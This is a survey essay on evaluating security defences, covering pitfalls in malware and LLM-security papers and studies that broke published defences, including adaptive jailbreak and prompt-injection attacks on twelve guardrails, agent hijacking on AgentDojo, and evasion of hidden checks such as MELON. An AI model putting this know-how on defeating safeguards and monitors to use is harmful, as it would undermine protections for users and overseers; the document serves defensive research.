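Researchers who need Android apps often take them from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. An app picked at random has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but an app that at least ten antivirus programs flag as malicious has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. If researchers ignore this, their harmless apps will come mostly from Google Play and their malware mostly from Chinese stores, and a detector can score well by telling the stores apart.

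Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. Each also had 1,000 malicious apps, which came from two Chinese stores in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. On each dataset they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features like the hypothetical spam filter in the previous section. They ran the comparison separately with the features of two published malware detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. In the table below, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malware caught.

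| | Drebin, different stores | Drebin, same store | Opseqs, different stores | Opseqs, same store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Drebin misses 36 out of 1,000 malicious apps in the first experiment and 154 in the second, but its accuracy hardly changes. Readers of a paper that reported only accuracy would not see the problem. Recall is more useful here because ten out of every eleven apps are harmless, and a detector that never raised an alarm would still be 91% accurate.

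Arp and colleagues also checked which features the classifier relied on. One of the five that counted most strongly towards "harmless" was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store an app came from. Even the lower figures are probably too high, because the experiment ignored the apps' dates and so allowed the classifier to train on apps newer than those it was tested on, which a real detector can't do.

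In the intrusion detection study, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector built from 13 small neural networks that examine 115 features of every packet, with a simple rule that counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alarm if the number is unusually high or low. They ran both on a two-hour recording, released by Kitsune's designers, of a network with three computers and nine household devices during a simulated infection by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. When each could wrongly flag one harmless packet in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the counting rule caught 99.6%. The recording was therefore too easy to justify using 13 neural networks. Arp and colleagues don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where an infection would make up a tiny share of the traffic.

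A simple classifier also beat VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% and used 18 times as many parameters.

In the fourth study, two methods for identifying a programmer from their code had learned to rely on unused template code that contestants in a programming competition copied from one entry to the next. When Arp and colleagues removed this code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original.

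### Seventy-two papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review of research on language models and security. The team searched eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, for papers from 2023 and 2024 that either studied the security of language models or used them for security tasks. More than 1,000 papers matched their keywords, and 72 met their criteria. Two of the 15 reviewers rated each paper independently, then discussed their differences and took any they couldn't resolve to a larger group. Besides rating a pitfall as fully or partly present, reviewers could rate it as "likely present" when they had good reason to suspect it but no direct evidence.

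Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. The most common was model ambiguity: in 53 papers (74%), the researchers did not identify their models precisely enough for anybody to repeat the experiment, and in another nine this was true of some models. Data leakage, where test material may have been in the training data, affected 47 papers (65%), though 27 of these were "likely" cases. In 34 papers (47%), the researchers drew conclusions about models they hadn't tested. About a third of the papers used models that could not process the whole input, and about a third relied on a single prompt or a vague one. The other four pitfalls are training on unchecked web data that somebody may have poisoned, trusting labels that a language model produced, training on a model's own output, and shortcuts in the data.

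Evertz and colleagues report that authors discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls found in their papers, and take this as a sign that most go unrecognised. Model ambiguity makes the figure look worse than it is. Nobody discussed this pitfall, which accounts for about a quarter of the instances, but an author who noticed that the model's version was missing would add it rather than discuss it. Excluding model ambiguity raises the share discussed to about 21%, which is still low.

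Their case studies suggest that leaving out a model's version can matter a lot. In one, they hid a secret key in a model's instructions and tried 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. 4.6% of the attempts succeeded against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. A paper that reported either figure for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would mislead anyone using the other version.

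Evertz and colleagues also tested models compressed to run on smaller computers (quantised models), with mixed results. For one copy of CodeLlama, a model for writing code, the attack success rate was 70% after the heaviest compression and 18% without any. For one copy of Llama 2, the most compressed version had the lowest rate, at 1.6% compared with 6.1% for the uncompressed one. They nevertheless conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable.

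To measure the effect of data leakage, they trained a model to find vulnerable code and added part of the test set to its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. They then looked for leakage in seven existing models, four of them commercial. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 pieces of code from a well-known public dataset, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model may have learned something from a text without being able to recite it, but it suggests that some of the "likely" cases may be harmless.

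The remaining case studies concerned input length and training on a model's own output. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could process no more than that. Such a model may never receive the faulty line. When Evertz and colleagues retrained a small model on its own code ten times in a row, its output became steadily less like what the original model would produce.

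### Faults that would matter without an attacker

Most of these faults, including leaked test data, bad labels, missing comparisons and vague model names, would matter even if nobody were trying to defeat the model. They would also spoil a study of crop diseases, for example. Only one of the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list, the inappropriate threat model, is entirely about attackers. Laboratory-only evaluation is partly about them, since a realistic trial might expose a detector to real attackers. But a trial can also be unrealistic for ordinary reasons, such as too little variety in the traffic.

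A paper could avoid all nine pitfalls in *Chasing Shadows* without stating what its attacker wants, knows or can do. Data poisoning is the pitfall closest to a missing description of the attacker, but the reviewers assessed it by checking whether researchers had verified their own training data.

That leaves the threat-model ratings of 30 papers as the only direct evidence in the two surveys. Five papers ignored attacks on the learning, and more than half had threat models that fell short to some extent. The papers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, five out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Some of the papers, such as those on website fingerprinting, describe attacks instead of defences. The reviewers had a separate category for papers to which this pitfall did not apply, and leaving those out would raise the percentages.

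The ratings don't show how many papers relied on informal analysis either. Arp and colleagues recommend precise threat models, adaptive attackers and, where possible, white-box attacks. But they define the pitfall as failing to consider the security of the learning, so a few sensible paragraphs about evasion might have earned a paper a milder rating. (The review by Apruzzese and colleagues can't supply that number, because it covered only papers that were already about attacking or defending models.)

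General faults can still weaken a security claim. Drebin treated play.google.com as a sign that an app was harmless, although an app's developer decides which addresses it contains. The corrected experiment did not test how a malware developer might exploit this. In both datasets, at least ten antivirus programs already recognised each malicious app. As Biggio explains, data collected earlier can't properly represent evasion and poisoning, so designers have to simulate these attacks against their own system. Fixing every other fault on the list would give a much better estimate of how the detector handles existing malware, but would leave its resistance to these attacks untested.

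### How far to trust the counts

All these figures depend on reviewers' judgement. Evertz and colleagues measured how consistent theirs was with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where *P*ₒ is the share of ratings on which reviewers agreed and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agreed 82% of the time, and a kappa of 0.28 means 71%.

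Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55. They agreed most on facts they could look up, such as whether the researchers varied the prompt (0.77) or identified the exact model (0.69). They agreed least about data leakage (0.28) and conclusions about untested models (0.27), which are the second and third most common pitfalls. They resolved nearly all their differences through discussion and decided only 25 of 648 ratings by majority vote. This produced one answer per paper, but another team might well have reached different totals for data leakage and conclusions about untested models.

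Arp and colleagues report agreement between reviewers of 0.832 on a similar measure, above the usual threshold of 0.8 for reliable ratings. This figure covers all ten pitfalls together, so it doesn't show how well the reviewers agreed about threat models. Reviewers who refine the definitions together are also likely to apply them the same way, whether or not the definitions are good.

Both groups reviewed only papers from leading conferences. A 2012 review of malware experiments by Rossow and colleagues found shortcomings both in top venues and elsewhere, according to the abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research community. Neither group's survey covers products whose makers publish nothing about how they tested them. Both surveys end in 2024 at the latest, so they can't show whether researchers have improved since.

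### Whether the faults change conclusions

A pitfall need not overturn a paper's result. Arp and colleagues would partly agree, since they say that all 30 papers they surveyed made excellent contributions. In their corrected test, Drebin still caught 85% of the malware, and the methods for identifying programmers kept most of their accuracy after retraining. The experiments with Kitsune and VulDeePecker were more damaging because they undermined the reason for using a complicated model on those datasets.

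How much a fault matters depends on what the researchers claimed. If the choice of app stores inflates two detectors' scores equally, the higher-scoring one may still be better, but a claim that it catches 96% of malware is no longer supported. It is also hard to generalise from so few cases. Arp and colleagues chose areas in which they had themselves published. Evertz and colleagues call their own case studies "illustrative lower bounds". "Illustrative" seems right, but "lower bounds" is too strong, since they chose most of the cases because the pitfalls were common, and their search for leakage in existing models found nothing.

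The objection is weaker when a study has no threat model. Anyone can rerun Drebin on better data and report how far recall falls. But if researchers never considered an attacker, they have no result for a better experiment to correct, only an untested claim that their technique would withstand an attack. They may still be right, but reading papers can't show how often such claims hold. Somebody has to attack the techniques to find out.

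## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Since 2002, several groups have re-examined defences that had been published as secure, looking for attacks the designers had missed. They worked on intrusion detection, image recognition, privacy and language models, and they seldom failed to find such attacks.

### An intrusion detector in 2002

Like stide, the detector pH watched a program's requests to its operating system. It compared every run of six requests with those seen in normal use, and the more unfamiliar runs it found, the more it slowed the program down. Anil Somayaji, one of its designers, had suggested that evading pH might be possible in principle but would be difficult in practice, and supported this with a brief example.

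Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the suggestion to the test. They chose pH because it was the only working system of its kind whose source code they could get. Their attacker knows how pH works and roughly what it has learned, and has already taken control of a program through a flaw that leaves no trace in its requests. Let *A* be the set of request sequences that pH accepts without an alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's purpose. An undetected attack exists if the two sets overlap:

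$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

*M* is very large because attackers can pad an attack with requests that have no effect, and nearly every kind of request can serve as padding. Wagner and Soto wrote a program that took less than a second to search for an overlap.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and picked an existing attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. Their first search found no version that would escape detection, because the attack used three kinds of request that never appeared in suitable positions in the training data. After a few hours experimenting with the search program, they found a version without those requests. It hid eight necessary steps among more than 120 irrelevant ones and contained no unfamiliar runs of requests, so making pH more sensitive would not have helped.

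Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they never ran the new attack against a protected machine, and only checked that stide, which is stricter than pH, would accept the sequence. They also acknowledge testing just one attack on one server program. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* objects that real intrusions contain many unfamiliar runs, and that having to hide them all will discourage attackers. Hiding them all took Wagner and Soto a few hours, although other attacks may be harder to rewrite.

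### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017, many researchers had tried to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly, mostly without success. Some turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers of this kind. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code.

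"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know that the detector existed. An attacker who knew the detector and its parameters could defeat all ten. Five made the network no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only with simple images.

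One defence retrained the network with an extra class, "adversarial", for suspicious images. It caught nearly all adversarial examples made with two older methods. It also caught 98.5% of those that Carlini and Wagner made with a stronger method without taking the defence into account. When they aimed the same method at the retrained network, every attack succeeded. On images of handwritten digits, these attacks had to change the image only 10% more on average than attacks on the unprotected network.

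Another detector ran the network many times, switching off randomly chosen parts of it, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They found that a badly scaled objective had prevented the search from making progress, and a new objective raised the attack's success rate to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated the detector's resistance. The detector still did better than the other nine, and on colour photographs it made attackers change images about five times as much, although a person could not see the difference.

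### Blocking a search without removing the weakness

A simplified example shows how gradient masking can stop an attack without making the model safer. Suppose an image is a single brightness value *x* between 0 and 1, and a model answers "cat" whenever the score 3 − 4*x* is positive. The image of a cat has *x* = 0.62, which scores 0.52, and the attacker may change *x* by up to 0.2. The score has a slope of −4, so the attacker knows to increase *x*. At 0.82 the score is −0.28, and the model gets the answer wrong.

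Now the designer adds a step that rounds *x* to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. The model receives 0.6 whether *x* is 0.62 or 0.63. Because the score no longer responds to small changes in *x*, an attack that follows the slope fails. But when *x* is 0.82, the model receives 0.8, the score is −0.2, and the answer is still wrong. Since rounding hardly changes *x*, an attacker can ignore it and use the slope of the original model to decide which way to move *x*.

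Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect an obfuscated gradient when the design of a defence causes it. Designers can also produce it with randomness, which changes the slope at every attempt, or with very long chains of calculation, which make the slope shrink to nothing or become extremely large. Attackers can get round the randomness by averaging over many attempts, and can often avoid the long calculation by describing the image differently.

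### Nine papers from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of the nine papers relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table gives some of the results as accuracy on attacked images.

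| Defence | Designers' result | Result after new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones, which has much the same effect as rounding. Under attack, a model that combined it with adversarial training was less accurate than one that used adversarial training alone, which scored 47%.

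Most of these designers had run experiments, and some had tried several attacks, but their claims often depended on dismissing an attack they had not run. The paper on the resizing defence considered an attack that would account for many more of the defence's random choices, and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded every time. The paper on PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradient would be too hard to calculate, but an approximate gradient was enough for the attack to work.

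### Defences that came with adaptive tests

By 2020, more designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from leading machine learning conferences, and got past every one. This result is more discouraging for designers than those of 2018, because these designers had attempted the kind of test that critics had asked for. Designers usually have less reason than outsiders to keep trying after an attack fails.

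Similar problems affect privacy defences without the guarantees of differential privacy. Aerni and colleagues re-evaluated some of these in 2024, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for language models, summarises their finding as another case in which weak attacks led to overstated benefits.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences against membership inference that uses a tokenizer, which splits text into fragments for a language model. It measures attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random item from the training data higher than a random item from elsewhere; guessing gives 0.5. One defence removes rare fragments from the tokenizer's vocabulary. At one setting, the best attack adapted to this defence still reached 0.761, and reducing that to about 0.591 meant removing roughly 115,000 fragments. Another defence, which randomised the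 order in which the tokenizer merges fragments, left the attack at about 0.71. Some defences weakened attacks that did not account for them, but adapted attacks could again detect membership. The researchers chose these defences themselves to test their own attack, so they were not outsiders refuting a published claim.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose recent defences that represented four approaches:

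- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the wording of the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to filter what goes into or comes out of the main one.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

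The team also used four families of attack, which all repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring it, and revising the most promising candidates. They used a gradient-based attack only against RPO, because such attacks are still unreliable for text. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes texts and learns from the scores they receive. In their search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with at most 800 queries for each test case. Neither of these last two attacks needs the target's parameters, but both need feedback from the defended system, including a detector's confidence score where there is one. The fourth family is attacks written by people, which came from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

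The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. The team checked all successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving its goal.

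To test defences of agents, which act on a user's behalf with tools such as email, the team used 80 test cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The next table shows results for two underlying models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. A static attack is AgentDojo's own fixed text. The search succeeds in a test case if any of its attempts works, and the median number of queries is calculated only from those successful cases. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

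| Defence | Gemini, static | Gemini, search | Median queries, Gemini | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
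| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

Every static attack failed against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have received a perfect score if tested on that model with those attacks. The search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. For MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of the model Llama 3.3, the reported success rate of static attacks was 2%. The search succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for ordinary Llama 3.3.

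The baselines also show that some defences helped a little. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no improvement in robustness over the undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but "no improvement" is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from 60 test cases to about 38. They report that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so part of this difference may be luck.

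MELON, described as a "provable defense" in the title of the paper that introduced it, runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Keeping that request secret gave little protection. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the hidden request, and in 95% with information about how MELON works.

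### People against the same defences

The contestants saw what the agent did in response to each attempt, but not which model it was or whether a defence was in use. Their success rate depends heavily on whether one counts submissions or scenarios. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it, a reduction of more than 95%. But at least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the team also gave to the search attack, which succeeded in only 69% of them.

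The comparison favours people, because hundreds of contestants worked on the scenarios while the search had one run at each. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The rates per submission are also hard to interpret, since they depend on who happened to take part. With PromptGuard, the success rate on one model rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, though the filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

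The designers of the twelve defences do not appear to have published a rebuttal. One of StruQ's designers, Chawin Sitawarin, was on the team that broke it. Another, David Wagner, had helped to break other people's defences in 2002, 2017 and 2018. If someone with Wagner's experience can publish a defence that fails this badly, other designers should put little trust in their own failure to find an attack.

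### Later tests of language-model defences

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions, though sometimes with lower success rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in 2025, with success rates above 50%. For *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave AI coding assistants the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden logic and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Skilled attackers may therefore be easier to obtain than they were in 2018.

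*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller effect. On one small language model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against static ones. That is much lower than Nasr and colleagues found, although the paper proposes a rival defence and its researchers had no reason to test the existing ones gently. The two studies used different models and attacks, and results from a weaker attack are less informative about the worst case.

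*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks designed to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before users received them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking answers for a known secret is probably easier than deciding whether an agent should send a particular email, and researchers have only begun to test defences outside the model with adaptive attacks.

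Many designers still do not run such tests, or run limited ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that, among recent defences for web-browsing agents, one had been hardened only against adaptive text attacks, another had been tested against a single fixed instruction aimed at it, and a third had not considered tailored attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026) claims "strong robustness" to mimicry for its intrusion detector, which it tested with a published tool that other researchers built to attack earlier detectors. The paper also explains why innocent-looking additions should make an intrusion more conspicuous to ProvAgent. That may be right, but the paper does not test an attacker who chooses those additions with ProvAgent in mind.

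*RAISED* (2026) sets a better example by claiming only that its defence resists static prompt injections. It also reports an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the search never received useful feedback, so it could not improve. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves the question open rather than presenting the result as a success.

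### How the attackers chose their targets

The most obvious objection to this record is that researchers who want to break a defence will choose a breakable one. This applies to some of the studies more than others. Wagner and Soto took the only detector they could get. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a range of approaches, not at random. They left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They stated this reason and noted that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks, but their results still don't cover that approach.

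The objection is much weaker against the studies of 2017 and 2018. Carlini and Wagner selected the first seven papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues selected every paper at one conference that met their criteria, including two whose claims they could not refute. If the nine papers in the second study were a random sample of similar defences, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 45% and 94%. Even the lower end of that range is bad for people who rely on such defences.

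Published attacks are also a selected sample, because a team that spends months failing to break a defence has little to publish. Nobody knows how often this happens. The 2018 study mostly avoids this problem because it reported on all nine papers.

### Large budgets and higher costs

Another objection is that the attackers in these studies had more time, skill and computing power than real ones. This is true of some of the attacks, especially those based on reinforcement learning. But when the search attack on Gemini succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. The attack also needs feedback, which is harder for a real attacker to get. Somebody who plants instructions in a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacts to them, though they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

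A defence may also be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. PIGuard reduced the success of static attacks on Gemini from 30% to 0% and raised the number of queries the search needed from 13 to 46. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, and 33 extra queries are unlikely to deter anyone. Athalye and colleagues argue that increasing the time needed to generate an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. That seems right for a single valuable target but not for spam, where the cost of each message matters.

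Whether a defence counts as broken also depends on what its designers claimed. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defences that alter a model's answers to stop competitors from training a copy on them. A defence that works well under one threat model can fail under another because of a single added token. Most of the image and language-model defences would look less like failures if their designers had claimed only to stop existing attacks or to make new ones harder to carry out, but they claimed more than that, and the new attacks refuted their claims.

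### The claims that held up

Athalye and colleagues could not push the robustness of two defences below what had been claimed for them. Both defences use adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, trains the network to minimise the same worst-case loss that testers use to measure robustness. During training, an attack searches for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the network learns from the altered image. The attacks change as the network changes, so the network cannot simply memorise a fixed set of them.

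Madry and colleagues had also evaluated their defence unusually well, testing for all the signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues later listed, such as one-step attacks that do better than iterative ones. The designers of the other defence, cascade adversarial training, had tested it with a strong search for adversarial examples before publication, which is why they claimed only 16% accuracy under attack.

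In both cases, only a modest claim survived. With adversarial training, the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others. Adversarial training was also difficult to apply to large collections of photographs. The result nevertheless helps to explain why StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers failed. Their designers had also trained models on attacks, but according to Nasr and colleagues, such training has produced meaningful robustness only when it keeps optimising the attacks as the model learns, and only against the kinds of attack used.

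### Defences nobody has attacked

Informal analysis often claims that an attacker could not do something, and this record is strong evidence against such claims. Designers wrote that an attack would be difficult in practice or computationally impossible, or relied on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. When skilled people tried, they often succeeded, sometimes within hours. Someone assessing a new technique can look for such claims and ask who has tested them.

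The record is weaker evidence about informal analysis as a whole. Many of the broken defences were published with a stated limit on the attacker and a fair number of experiments, and the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined came with adaptive tests. None of the studies compared defences supported by informal arguments with otherwise similar defences that outsiders had tested systematically, so we cannot tell from the record how much difference the method of argument makes.

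These studies also don't give a failure rate for techniques that nobody has attacked or deployed. They mostly cover published research on image classifiers and language models, where attackers can choose among a huge number of inputs. A fraud detector inside a bank may give attackers far fewer choices and no feedback, but it may also be weaker than anything in these studies, since published defences have at least had reviewers. Even for products on the market, such as Model Armor, the experiments show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone carries one out.

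## Whether a systematic evaluation measures security or only the attacks tried

Designers whose defences were broken had usually tested them, but better attackers later overturned the results. A critic can raise the same doubt about any search that finds no successful attack, however systematic it was. The search may have measured only resistance to the attacks tried, and calling that security would overstate the result.

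### What 629 failed attempts can establish

Suppose testers make 629 attempts to hijack an AI agent and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/629} \approx 0.48\%,$$

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 0.48%.

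Attackers can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − 0.995^*K*, which is 99.3% when *K* is 1,000. To hold an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success, the success probability per attempt, *p*, would have to be about 0.005%, and the testers would need some 58,400 attempts without a success to establish that.

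An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions behind these figures. The bound covers only attacks drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Let *q*ₖ be the share of the testers' attempts that belong to kind *k*, and *s*ₖ the success rate of that kind. The testers measure the average on the left, while an attacker who finds the best kind gets the maximum on the right:

$$\sum_k q_k s_k \;\le\; \max_k s_k$$

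If 95% of the testers' attempts are of a kind that never works and 5% are of a kind that works one time in ten, the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who uses only the second kind needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of success, compared with 919 at the average rate. The testers may also miss a kind of attack. One that they try once in a thousand attempts on average has a 53% chance of not appearing among the 629, and it might work every time.

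AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, has this weakness. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* calls it "inherently static" because it generates its attacks from a fixed distribution. An adaptive attack that needed few resources succeeded far more often on the same tasks.

The assumption that attempts are independent also fails. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the formula for *K* independent attempts understates the risk. The formula can overstate the risk when an attacker only repeats the same attack. If the 0.5% average comes from one case in 200 where the attack always succeeds and 199 where it never does, a thousand attempts at one of those 199 will all fail.

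When CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, repeated attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every case had an independent 57% chance per attempt, two attempts would already have succeeded in 82% of cases. Repetition must therefore have helped much less in some cases than in others.

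### Why a failed search means less for language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The group includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who have broken many published defences. The paper compares jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers on all three points.

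For example, an attacker might be given a picture of a cat and allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The attack succeeds if the classifier no longer labels the picture "cat". The limit is artificial, but some limit makes sense, since replacing the cat with a dog would not be an attack. A program can check whether an attack succeeded, and on this problem automated searches did better than people and consistently found worst-case attacks.

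Nobody has formally defined the "harmful" text that attackers try to make chatbots produce. The developer wants such text never to appear, whatever the user writes, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Role-play, very long inputs and strings of gibberish have all worked. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it, which would be a trivial way to ruin an image classifier. Some cases are still doubtful, such as when a model repeats a harmful passage on request, because it has produced harmful text without revealing any new weakness.

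Searching for attacks is also harder on chatbots than on image classifiers. Gradients are a poor guide for text, and researchers often pursue a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing. Rando and colleagues consider the resulting searches close to random, and report that the best attacks now often come from human experts. When a search stops improving, testers have some reason to think it is near the worst case if the target is an image classifier, but hardly any if it is a chatbot.

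Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that jailbreaks ought to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should not give instructions for explosives in any context. They reply that an attacker can split the request into innocent-looking questions. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may generally be true, but think newer models have fewer ordinary failures and have hardly improved in the worst case.

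"Not making any progress" is too strong, because if evaluations are as unreliable as Rando and colleagues say, they can't establish a lack of progress either. The argument is also weaker for prompt injection, where they acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear. If the goal is to make an agent send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it. Searching through all possible texts is still difficult.

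### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust the number of attacks found, which testers might cite as evidence that their evaluation measures security and not only the attacks tried. The paper studies a common way of hardening an agent, in which developers run an automated attacker against it, keep every attack that works, and retrain the agent on the collection.

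RL-Hammer and PISmith are attack tools that each train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for success. One comparison ran both tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and succeeded at least once on 69% of the cases. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded at least once on 33%.

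He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that had not been used in training either copy. One was static, and the other two were searches that revise the attack text for up to about 250 attempts per case. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 cases and the other copy in 11.

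They repeated the comparison on a second model and with a second method of retraining, in which the agent learns to imitate how it behaves when it is not under attack. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the strongest of the three attacks succeeded. PIPETTE is the tool that He and colleagues propose.

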